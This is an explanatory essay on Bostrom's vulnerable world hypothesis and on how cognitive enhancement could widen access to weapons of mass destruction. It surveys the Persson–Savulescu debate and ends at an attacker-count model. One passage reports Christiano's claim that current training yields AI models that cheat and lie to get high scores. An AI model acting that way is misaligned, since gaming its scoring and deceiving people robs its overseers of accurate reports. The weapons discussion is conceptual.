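# Cognitive Enhancement and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

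## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the idea of cognitive enhancement

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its present, loosely governed condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2019 in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Cognitive enhancement is a lasting increase in a person's own ability to learn, reason and solve problems. If a destructive technology stays out of most people's hands partly because it is hard to master, then making many people much more intelligent could have the same effect as a dangerous new invention.

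### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. If someone did, they could not put it back, because people cannot un-invent things.

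Humanity's inventions have so far turned out well overall. World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. But this record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because a civilization that had invented a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, would not be around to assess its record.

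Bostrom uses "technology" broadly to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and ways of organizing people, as well as machines. He also admits that the urn is a crude model. The colour of a ball drawn from an urn is a complete surprise, whereas researchers often have some clue about what they will find, and one invention tends to lead to others. Instead of a single careful hand drawing the balls, he suggests picturing a crowd of prospectors competing for gold, glory and citations. Another simplification that matters here is that a ball's colour is fixed from the start, whoever draws it. Bostrom's formal statement is more careful, because it makes the danger depend on the kind of world that receives the invention.

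### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

Bostrom calls the way the world works now the semi-anarchic default condition, and he gives it three features. The first is a limited capacity for preventive policing, which means monitoring people closely enough to stop a destructive act before they carry it out. No state can make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do something illegal, even if more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes it. Murders, for example, still happen despite states' efforts to prevent them. The second feature is limited global governance. States have no reliable mechanism for solving coordination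 problems with one another, especially where they see vital security interests at stake. The third is the wide range of human motives. Many people act for money, power, status or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Political scientists have long described relations between states as anarchic, because no government stands above them. Bostrom argues that there is also some anarchy within states, because even a well-run state cannot perfectly control what its citizens do. This matters more as a single citizen becomes able to cause more damage.

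Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. At today's population, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion people. As a share of everyone alive, that is more than double the combined toll of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War. Bostrom compares the economic threshold to the Great Depression, which cut world output by no more than about 15 per cent, with most of the loss recovered a few years later. Both thresholds are very high but well short of human extinction. Bostrom chose them because he wants to know when staying in the default condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would accept a lot more of it if nothing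 else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

The hypothesis's prediction of catastrophe is conditional on technological development continuing and the default condition persisting, and people could in principle change either. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technological development, change the distribution of human motives, make preventive policing extremely effective, or establish effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in restricting technology or changing motives, and devotes much of his effort to policing and governance, including a scheme for continuous surveillance of everybody. A vulnerability can also close without these measures if somebody finds an affordable defence.

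Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be at all confident that it is false. His argument can't support much more than that, because his main examples are counterfactual histories and imagined technologies. They make it plausible that a black ball could exist, but leave the probability of drawing one almost entirely unsettled.

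### Easy nukes

The best known of these examples starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that the eminent nuclear physicist Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed Szilard so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom changes only this fact and supposes that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object placed between two sheets of glass.

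Szilard sees at once that he must keep this secret, but he has no good way to do it. If he asks other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, few will listen, but telling them would spread the secret. At first it takes somebody like Szilard to have the idea. As physics advances, working it out will "no longer take genius", and any inventive student of science or engineering will be able to do it.

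Szilard then turns to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and they write to President Roosevelt. The real letter helped to start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. In the imagined history, the government instead tries to ban nuclear physics. It has to close university departments and expel staff and students without explaining why. The expelled physicists speculate about the reason, and some guess correctly. Some of those who do tell a colleague to impress him, or publish the secret because they oppose the ban. Government employees accidentally reveal information, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

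The remaining option is for the authorities to try to remove all glass, metal and sources of current from circulation. They might have the political support to attempt this after a few cities had been destroyed. Removing metal would be hopeless because civilization can hardly do without it, and glass and batteries would be very hard to round up. In the meantime, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and people curious about the result would go on destroying cities. The survivors would leave the towns and live without electricity or glass, under constant police raids and watched by paid informers. Anyone who owned the wrong materials might be executed on the spot.

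Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, people remember the method, and their descendants can use it again as soon as they relearn how to make sheet glass and generators.

The story is an extreme case, since the ingredients are everywhere, the assembly is trivial and no defence exists. But it shows what protected people in the real case, which was that physics happened to make bombs hard to build. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no group other than a state has ever had one. Treaties and efforts against proliferation deserve part of the credit, but they relied on the fact that a bomb needs a scarce material that takes large plants to produce. Inspectors can track enriched uranium in a way that they could never track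 window panes.

### How ease and destructiveness trade off

Easy nukes illustrate Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, a technology "so destructive and so easy to use" that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single incident does, the less easy it has to be to cause one, and vice versa.

Bostrom compares three hypothetical scenarios. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and the world is plainly vulnerable. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. The threat from a well-funded terrorist organization would rise considerably, but most cities would probably survive, so this may not count as a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the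 same team and the same year of work produce a biological agent that can kill billions when released at a single point. Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years. Real groups have sought both nuclear and biological weapons, including Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

The risk from a Type-1 vulnerability depends mostly on how many empowered actors, the people with the ability and means to use a given destructive technology, also belong to the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could and that no threat of punishment would stop them. If the rate were exactly one in a million and all eight billion people on Earth were empowered, there would be about 8,000 attackers. If only ten thousand specialists were empowered, the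 expected number would be 0.01, so there would most likely be none. This calculation assumes that specialists are as inclined to mass murder as everyone else. The attackers would not need to cooperate or even know of each other, because a few hundred people who each destroyed one city could devastate a civilization.

Bostrom describes three other types of vulnerability. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors such as states can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. They would have that incentive if, for example, whoever struck first in a nuclear war could expect to escape retaliation. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the combined damage is devastating. This could happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and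 people who use it in good faith accidentally devastate civilization.

Raising human intelligence might affect all of these types, but it bears most directly on Type-1, the only one in which the danger comes from the number of people able to cause destruction.

### Cognitive enhancement

Bostrom's 2019 paper does not discuss cognitive enhancement as a source of vulnerability. Its closest discussion is a note on moral enhancement, meaning interventions to improve motives such as altruism and the sense of justice. In the note, Bostrom suggests that a small gain in benevolence across many people might make strong governance easier to achieve, and he refers to the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who have argued that raising intelligence alone is dangerous.

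The omission is a little surprising, since he measures ease of use throughout by the user's abilities. His scenarios depend on what a fool, a semi-skilled team, or an inventive student could do. He also allows that a new black-ball technology might at first require expertise and special equipment, and that it might be several years before an average individual could master it. In all these cases, the technology becomes easier to use while the average individual's abilities stay the same.

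Ten years earlier, Bostrom had written favourably about enhancement in its own right. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009) defines cognitive enhancement as "the amplification or extension of core capacities of the mind" by improving internal or external systems for processing information. This definition includes education, caffeine, e-mail, the World Wide Web and even academic peer review. Bostrom and Roache keep it broad so that people don't fixate on biology when other routes may be more practical. A narrower definition, a lasting increase in a person's own ability, is more useful for asking who could build a weapon. It excludes coffee, because the effects wear off, and search engines, because they are not part of the person. Schooling is a borderline case, since it counts only to the extent that it permanently improves someone's general ability to reason rather than just teaching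 them facts.

Help from an AI system is the hard case. Bostrom and Roache could still distinguish biomedical enhancement from external aids by the range of tasks each improved. Drugs typically improved performance on a laboratory task by only 10 to 20 per cent, but they tended to help with every task that used the same faculty. Memory tricks could improve performance on one memorization task by 1,000 per cent or more while doing nothing for any other, and external tools were similarly specialized. This distinction is weaker now, because an AI system in 2026 is an external tool that can help with almost any intellectual task.

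AI assistance and cognitive enhancement still differ in who has the ability. Someone who asks an AI system how to solve a technical problem depends on the company that runs it. The company can refuse, record the request or close the account, although it loses most of that control once people can run the model on their own machines. The user also has to understand the answer well enough to act on it and to notice when it is wrong. A person with enhanced cognition needs nobody's permission to think, leaves no record of thinking, and can use the ability in the laboratory when something goes wrong that written instructions don't cover. AI can spread faster, though, because a new version of a program can reach millions of users in a day, whereas enhancement has to change people one at a time.

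"Strong enhancement" here means a gain of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points or more, far more than any available method produces. IQ tests are an imperfect measure of general cognitive ability, usually scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points. A gain of 30 points would take an average person to 130, a score that about one person in 44 reaches. A gain of 50 points would take them to 150, which about one in 2,300 reach.

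Writers disagree about how large an increase in intelligence counts as "strong" amplification. The online essay *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* sets the threshold at a gain of 2.5 standard deviations, or about 37 IQ points, but calls its cutoffs arbitrary. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) reserves the word for something far more extreme. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he estimates at one in a trillion, because he believes nobody now alive can steer the creation of advanced AI to a good end.

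Small gains matter too when enough people have them, because very high IQ scores are rare. In an example from the *FAQ*, a random tenth of the population gains half a standard deviation, or only seven or eight points. Scores of 160 and above become about seven times as common among those people, and about 1.6 times as common in the population as a whole.

### Information hazards and aligned superintelligence

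People who worry about dangerous technologies usually think first of controlling information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information, for instance because it enables somebody to cause harm. Bostrom distinguishes data hazards from idea hazards. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard is dangerous even without details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb may be all the guidance required by "a suitably prepared developer", who can work out the rest. Learning that somebody else has succeeded can sometimes be enough.

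How dangerous a piece of information is depends on who receives it. A hint that is useless to most readers may be enough for a few, and cognitive enhancement could increase the number of those few even if nothing new is published. But there are limits to what anyone can work out from a hint, because some of what a weapon-maker needs is tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to convey in writing. How far intelligence can make up for missing practice is an empirical question.

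Gating means controlling who may obtain something, when, and on what conditions. Governments already gate plutonium. It is less clear who would gate strong cognitive enhancement, but one candidate is an aligned superintelligence. People generally use "superintelligence" to mean an AI far more capable than any human, and an aligned one would also reliably act for the good of humanity. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* quotes Mark Zuckerberg's definition, "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", and notes that superintelligence remains hypothetical and has no agreed threshold.

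No aligned superintelligence exists as of December 2026. In lectures that November, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI better than the best humans at almost everything may arrive soon. He also argued that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. Asking what an aligned superintelligence would do therefore assumes that the alignment problem, which is still open, has been solved.

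In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement from the end of November 2026, OpenAI warns that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The company proposes limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, which would rise as human capabilities grow. On that view, human enhancement would be a reason to permit more capable machines. A superintelligence able to offer enhancement to everyone would face a different decision, since it would have to consider what people might do with their new abilities.

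Making large numbers of people much more intelligent might turn destructive technologies that are now hard to build into a Type-1 vulnerability, or it might make society peaceful and well defended enough to be safer overall. If the danger is real, it also matters whether anyone can restrict general intelligence as governments try to restrict dangerous information, and whether an aligned superintelligence would have good reason to withhold enhancement or hand it out slowly.

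## Persson and Savulescu's argument against enhancing intelligence alone

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the two philosophers Bostrom refers to, published "The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement" in 2008, eleven years before his paper on vulnerable worlds. They argue that making people more intelligent is dangerous unless people also become morally better.

### The five points

Persson and Savulescu sum up their case in five points. Their critic, the bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes all of them in full. In paraphrase:

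1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to bring about an equally great benefit.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, makes it increasingly possible for small groups or even single individuals to harm millions of people, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. Even if only a tiny fraction of humanity is immoral enough to want to do this, a population as large as the Earth's is bound to include some such people, unless humanity undergoes extensive moral enhancement.
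4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and is not likely to be possible in the near future.
5. Therefore scientific progress is "in one respect for the worse", because it makes the misuse of weapons of mass destruction likelier. Cognitive enhancement adds to this badness by speeding science up, until people find and apply effective means of moral enhancement.

Points 2, 3 and 4 are mainly empirical claims about how science affects the difficulty of mass killing, how human motives vary, and how soon a technology will arrive. Point 1 is partly empirical, since it depends on how often people have the chance to kill or to save, but "equally great" also requires some way of measuring a harm against a benefit. Point 5 is evaluative, though it relies only on the judgement that making mass murder more likely is bad, which hardly anybody disputes. The list omits the value judgement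 that people do dispute, which is how much weight to give a small chance of total catastrophe against large and fairly certain benefits.

Much of this argument anticipates Bostrom. The people in point 3 are what he calls the apocalyptic residual, and point 2 describes a world moving towards a Type-1 vulnerability. Point 1 has no counterpart in his definition, and the conclusion as worded doesn't need it. If more people become able to commit mass murder and some of them want to, misuse becomes more likely, however easy it is to do good. The ease of harming matters only to the question of whether the same science would also bring enough protection to outweigh the danger. Harris still spends the most effort on this point.

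### Ultimate harm

Persson and Savulescu call the worst possible misuse "ultimate harm", meaning an act that makes worthwhile life on this planet forever impossible. They defined the term in "The Turn for Ultimate Harm" (2011), a reply to one critic, and used it again in "Getting Moral Enhancement Right" (2011), their reply to Harris.

Ultimate harm is a far stricter standard than Bostrom's "devastation", because a pandemic could devastate civilization in his sense and still leave billions of survivors with lives worth living. So evidence that a weapon could devastate civilization is not evidence that it could cause ultimate harm. Persson and Savulescu assert that a superpower could already exterminate all sentient life with its nuclear weapons, a very strong claim because it includes ocean animals as well as every human being. They also expect perhaps millions of people to gain the power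 to destroy life on Earth this century, through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. They offer little support for either claim beyond citing the astronomer Martin Rees's book *Our Final Century*.

### Whether harming is easier than benefiting

The 2008 paper illustrates point 1 with the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting, in which Seung-Hui Cho killed 32 people with two handguns. The killings took a couple of minutes, and Persson and Savulescu remark that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time.

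Harris calls this "manifestly absurd". Someone who raises the alarm in a burning school may save more people than that in the same time. In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb on Flight 253 to Detroit, which had 290 people on board, about nine times as many as Cho killed. Harris adds that politicians can save thousands or even millions of lives by voting for famine relief or a vaccine programme, which takes only a few minutes.

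Persson and Savulescu reply that they claimed only that opportunities to save many lives at once are rarer than opportunities to kill as many, not that they never arise. Anyone who drives in a densely populated area could, on any day, kill a number of people by ploughing into a crowd. To save as many, the driver would have to come across a large group in mortal danger and be able to remove the danger, and most drivers never will. They concede that a person in a rich country could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. But that opportunity depends on enormous global inequality and on the many people who built the agencies. For a fair comparison, they suggest imagining equally efficient "harm agencies" that sell cheap killing, with no laws to restrain them.

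This is a good answer about frequency, but the car example is a poor guide to the harms at issue. It supports point 1 for a few dozen deaths, whereas the argument concerns millions. Killing millions is very difficult too, and no small group has done it without a state behind it. Persson and Savulescu's example of nuclear terrorism assumes that the terrorist already has weapons-grade plutonium, which skips the hardest step. The driving example doesn't show whether enhancement would increase the number of people someone could easily kill.

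Smallpox is a better test because it is on the right scale. Harris points out that it killed nearly 400,000 Europeans a year near the end of the eighteenth century. Permanent prevention saves next year's victims as well as this year's, so he thinks it is unlikely to save fewer lives than the disease had taken. Vaccines and semi-automatic handguns both took a long time to develop, but once a vaccine exists, it can be given quickly. Giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as Cho's shooting did.

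Persson and Savulescu compare the effort of eradicating smallpox with the effort of releasing it. The World Health Organization's eradication campaign ran from 1967 to 1977 and had to reach every country, including the worst governed. By what they call a rough and generous estimate, the campaign took those ten years to save 300 million lives, the number smallpox killed in the twentieth century. They say a concerted release of the virus would kill at least as many people much more quickly. It would also take less medical knowledge than discovering a vaccine.

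Harris has the better case on the size of the benefit, because eradication goes on saving people every year and the estimate of 300 million covers only one century. But Persson and Savulescu argue more convincingly that infecting people with a disease is easier than protecting them from it. They add that even if the two were equally easy, an attacker could choose another weapon. Their example was Ebola, for which researchers then had only an experimental vaccine that worked in monkeys if given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators have since licensed an Ebola vaccine, but an attacker still needs only one undefended means of attack, so defenders have to block them all. More capable defenders might block them faster than attackers find them.

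Persson and Savulescu then argue that harming would be easier than benefiting even if saving a life were as easy as ending one. A person stays alive only while a huge number of conditions hold. Removing any one kills the person and takes away all the good the rest of their life would have contained. Someone who saves a life secures only one of these conditions, on one occasion, and so can't claim credit for all the good that follows. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only if all or most of the cards stay in place and falls when somebody removes one.

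The part about credit is hard to reconcile with Persson and Savulescu's own definition of a benefit, which is making someone better off than they would have been without the action. Suppose a woman is drowning and will have forty good years if a passer-by pulls her out. The rescue leaves her forty good years better off, and a murder at the same moment of her life would have left her forty good years worse off, so on their definition the benefit and the harm are equal. The house of cards explains why there are so many more ways to wreck a complicated system than to keep it working, and hence why chances to do harm are so common, but it doesn't show that each killing outweighs each rescue.

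The asymmetry is much more convincing for ultimate harm. Harris objects that if a madman can destroy the world instantly with a doomsday machine, a good person can save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu answer that the rescuer has saved the world only for now, because another madman may try tomorrow, or an asteroid may strike. The destroyer has to succeed only once. If the chance of ultimate harm were a constant one in a thousand each year, the chance of avoiding it for a thousand years would be 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. But this reasoning applies to natural dangers as well as to wicked people, so it doesn't automatically support slowing down the science that might protect against them.

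Persson and Savulescu keep this premise in *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), where they use the car example again to argue against the philosopher William MacAskill. He is hopeful about the far future because people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. They accept this claim about motives, but reply that people also do harm by mistake, or as a side effect of seeking some advantage for themselves and those close to them. If harm is easier to cause than benefit, these unintended effects will tend to be bad.

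### Fenton's dilemma

In *The perils of failing to enhance*, the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton (2010) identified a problem with Persson and Savulescu's remedy, which is biological moral enhancement by means such as drugs or genetic changes. Nobody knows how to do this well enough, and the two admit that finding out would take significant scientific advances. Cognitive enhancement is one way to get those advances sooner, so holding it back because it is dangerous would also delay the moral enhancement that is supposed to remove the danger. Fenton thinks it difficult, "if not simply inconsistent", to call for faster moral enhancement and slower science.

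Fenton also thinks Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of science. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, which they said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton objects that the gains look small only to people who already live well, and could be very large for people who struggle with disease, disability or crop failure. On the figures she reports, entering the lottery has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than half of everything the player owns, so the example shows nothing special about catastrophes.

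Her other objection is that declining to enhance people may itself be fatal. Climate change could become irreversible before scientists of ordinary ability find a way to deal with it, while cleverer engineers, economists and politicians might find one in time. She borrows the philosopher Allen Buchanan's idea that enhancement has network effects, so each enhanced person gains more when others are enhanced too. This contradicts the 2008 paper's suggestion that one person's cognitive enhancement is likely to be bad for everyone else.

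Replying in "The Turn for Ultimate Harm", Persson and Savulescu accepted that developing moral enhancement would take humanity further into the danger that modern science had created. They said their case relied on giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe, which they tried to justify, and not on a low estimate of science's benefits. They also went further than in 2008, arguing that once technology had given people the means of ultimate harm, about half a century earlier, its continued development became worse all things considered for as long as people could not handle those means responsibly.

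Giving special weight to catastrophe affects both choices, so it does not settle the matter in Persson and Savulescu's favour. If a slight risk that an enhanced society destroys itself deserves extra weight, so does a slight risk that an unenhanced society fails to stop a pandemic or an asteroid. The choice depends on which risk is larger, and a rule about weighting can't determine that.

The weighting also doesn't remove the dilemma about moral enhancement. The philosopher Vojin Rakić (2012), in *The current debate*, judged the reply largely successful but thought it left this objection unanswered. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu answer it by asking why people can't have both kinds of enhancement. Cognitive enhancement could speed up research in general, and governments and universities could direct some of that research towards moral enhancement. This answer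 is consistent, but it is a large concession, because people would live for some time with faster science and no moral enhancement, the combination described as dangerous in the five points.

### The deaths that delay would cause

Harris takes the argument to recommend delaying cognitive enhancement until adequate moral enhancement is available, which Persson and Savulescu admit is a long way off. He objects that during a delay of unknown length, people would go on dying from causes that faster science could have prevented. Harris had made a similar argument about political violence thirty years earlier. Following the historian Barrington Moore Jr, he held that people who count the victims of a revolution must also count those whom the existing order kills year after year. Harris finds it ironic that Savulescu, who had previously opposed delays to medical innovation, now defends one.

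Suppose, for illustration, that cognitive enhancement would save a million lives a year and moral enhancement is twenty years away. Waiting would mean 20 million more deaths, or 0.25 per cent of the world's eight billion people. If only people alive now count, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of everyone's death by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If future generations also count, a much smaller reduction would justify it, because ultimate harm would prevent them from ever living. Someone could therefore accept every empirical claim in the 2008 paper and still reject delay, or think the danger tiny and still support it.

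Harris doubts that waiting would lower the chance at all, since enhanced scientists might develop antidotes to engineered diseases or ways of diverting asteroids. He adds that disaster can also come from incompetence, quoting Rees's warning that "in a global village there will be global village idiots". Moral enhancement would not reduce incompetence, but cognitive enhancement might. Persson and Savulescu respond that they called moral enhancement necessary for safety, not sufficient. That is a fair reading of point 3, but it does not answer Harris's suggestion that cognitive enhancement could help prevent disaster. They have since moved towards his view. In their 2024 article they write that cognitive enhancement is "perhaps also" necessary, so that people can better predict the consequences of what they do.

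### What they concluded

Persson and Savulescu deny that they ever recommended putting cognitive enhancement on hold. In 2008 they concluded that cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement makes things worse in one respect. They counted this as a reason not to support it for the foreseeable future, but acknowledged that there were also reasons to support it and said they had not tried to decide which reasons were stronger. They expected research into cognitive enhancement to continue, and held that if it did, research into moral enhancement had to accompany it. They also held that moral enhancement should be compulsory if it ever became safe and effective.

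Harris calls the caveat about the balance "disingenuous", and other passages in the paper help explain why. He quotes one in which Persson and Savulescu describe the increased risk as "unacceptable" and say that eliminating it would take a moral enhancement that extends to everybody. In *Too Smart for Our Own Good*, a column posted by the Oxford Martin School, Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, quotes another passage, in which they write that the growth of knowledge will be "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". Taken by itself, that is a judgment about the overall effect of the growth of knowledge, not just about one respect in which it is bad.

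Persson and Savulescu consider Harris's reading uncharitable because they often qualify the claim. They add that it would hardly be coherent for them to hold back research that might be needed to find moral enhancement in time. Gordon and Ragonese (2023) side with Harris in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*. They think that if cognitive enhancement is unacceptably risky without moral enhancement, and moral enhancement is far away, a long delay follows whether or not anyone recommends it, and that this delay would hold up moral enhancement too.

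Persson and Savulescu give a reason against enhancing intelligence alone, sometimes in language that makes it sound decisive. Their considered policy is to pursue both cognitive and moral enhancement. They say it would be "all well and good" if cognitive means were enough to improve people morally, but they doubt this because people often know what is right and fail to do it.

### Faster science and abler wrongdoers

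Fenton complains that Persson and Savulescu don't always distinguish scientific progress from cognitive enhancement, which is only one means to it. The distinction matters because enhancement could lead to catastrophe in two ways.

First, enhanced researchers could discover new weapons or make old ones cheaper, and the results could reach people who want to use them, even if those people are not enhanced themselves. Point 2 covers this process, which was already happening before anyone proposed to enhance researchers with drugs or genetic changes. Second, some malevolent people could receive enhancement and become able to use knowledge that was previously too difficult for them. This could happen even if all research stopped. Persson and Savulescu allow for it when they say that enhancement might accelerate the advance of science "or its application", but none of the five points includes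 it explicitly.

Harris's objection about delay is strongest against worries about faster science, because the benefits and the dangers come from the same laboratories. A society that slows down research on pathogens also slows down research on vaccines. When the worry is that enhancement would make wrongdoers more capable, the benefits and the dangers come largely from different people. If the few who would misuse enhancement could be identified, withholding it from them would sacrifice very little of the benefit. That is part of the appeal of Gordon and Ragonese's proposal to enhance researchers who work on moral enhancement before enhancing the general public. But the proposal would not stop a well-meaning researcher's discovery from reaching someone else.

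## How higher intelligence could turn an existing technology into a black ball

How easy a technology is to use depends on who is trying to use it. Suppose somebody had published a method for making a pathogen that could kill billions, and only a few hundred people in the world were clever enough to carry it out. The world would probably survive, because most likely none of them would want to make the pathogen. If millions of others then became equally clever, some probably would want to, and the world would have a Type-1 vulnerability even though nobody had invented a new weapon.

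Definitions of dangerous technology tend to assume a particular kind of user. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether anyone will ever discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure for doing catastrophic damage to humanity. An individual or small group with "a typical education and typical resources" must be able to follow it. A procedure that is too hard for typical people today could meet this definition if typical people became more intelligent.

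In an earlier essay, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) explains why he no longer thinks that the existence of such recipes depends only on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. Whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends, among other things, on how well people's immune systems can make antibodies against it, which is partly an accident of history. How intelligent people are is another fact of this kind, and enhancement would change it.

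*Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes a joke by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world "drops by one point" every 18 months. At that rate, the minimum would take 45 years to fall by 30 points. Raising everyone's IQ by 30 points would make the same people capable of destroying the world, as fast as the enhancement could spread. But while a better laboratory kit makes one technique easier, a general gain in intelligence makes almost every difficult technique easier at once, including those that defenders use.

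People disagree about how little ability a person now needs to engineer an organism. In discussing one of the "myths" it challenges, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a critique of common fears about engineered organisms, quotes a 2008 article's scenario of "practically anybody with an average IQ" creating new organisms in a home garage.

### Wider use, private discovery and faster research

Higher intelligence could spread destructive power through three mechanisms: wider use, private discovery and faster research.

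Higher intelligence could widen the use of an existing technology by enabling more people to carry out published techniques. This would also weaken a safeguard. Bostrom suggests that while only specialists can use a dangerous new biological technique, closer screening of applicants for laboratory jobs could noticeably reduce the risk. That might allow a few years to prepare other defences. Screening would achieve much less if many outsiders were able enough to master the technique from a published description.

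Private discovery means that individuals work out for themselves what nobody has published. In a mild example, Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that after McPhee printed the remark in a book, at least two readers developed plausible designs of their own. Neither design led to a bomb, because governments control the necessary nuclear material. The episode shows that a hint can be enough for a capable reader to work out a design, and that the design may not be the hardest thing to get.

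Nielsen's 2023 essay also argues that billions of years of chance has produced only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter. This answers a common argument that nothing much worse remains to be found, because any catastrophically unstable arrangement that was easy to produce would already have arisen by chance in the Earth's history. Someone who understands the material could concentrate on the arrangements most likely to cause trouble instead of searching at random.

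The person who makes a private discovery need not be malicious. Bostrom points out that when many people can each independently take an action, such as publishing a dangerous secret, one of them almost certainly will. Some may publish because they believe openness is safer. Anyone able to follow the published method can then use it.

Enhanced scientists and engineers do research faster, so they draw more balls from the urn each year. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay on human intelligence amplification, asks whether amplification would increase existential risk by producing more smart people who go on to build artificial general intelligence that is misaligned by default. Because one invention tends to lead to others, enhanced researchers pursuing a beneficial technology might also draw a black ball.

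Faster research mainly changes the timing of discoveries. If ordinary scientists would discover a disastrous technique in 60 years, scientists who worked three times as fast would discover it in 20, and they would also make many protective discoveries sooner. Wider use of a technique can be worse, because it could make the world vulnerable to something that people of ordinary ability might have lived with indefinitely.

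### Whether enhancement is itself a black ball

Bostrom defines technology broadly enough that a method of cognitive enhancement would be a ball from the urn. It is hard to call it a black ball, though, because in a world without any weapon capable of mass destruction, more intelligent people would have no means of devastating civilization until they invented one. Enhancement is dangerous in combination with other technologies, some of which are tolerable only because few people can use them.

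The formal version of the vulnerable world hypothesis allows for enhancement to turn an existing technology into a black ball, because it refers to "a set of capabilities" and not to a single invention. If enhancement makes a weapon too easy to use, creating a Type-1 vulnerability, it is more accurate to call the weapon the black ball than to apply that term to enhancement.

Universal education also allows far more people to follow a chemistry paper, and nobody calls it a black ball. Strong enhancement would differ from schooling in degree, so the size of its effect matters more than what to call it.

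The order of events also matters. If enhancement came after several destructive techniques were already in the scientific literature, it could turn them all into black balls at about the same time, and each would have a reassuring record of never having caused a disaster. If enhancement came first, a new technique might be a black ball as soon as it was published.

Enhancement might be somewhat easier to undo than the discovery of an easy way to make nuclear weapons. If people could not inherit enhancement, a society that stopped providing it would return to ordinary levels of ability as the enhanced generation died. But that would take most of a lifetime, and any weapons that generation had invented or simplified would remain.

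### A model of who is able and willing

A simple model shows how large the effect of wider use could be. Suppose that a destructive technology already exists, that anyone can find out how it works, and that only people above some level of ability can use it. Then:

expected attackers = population × share above the ability threshold × share willing

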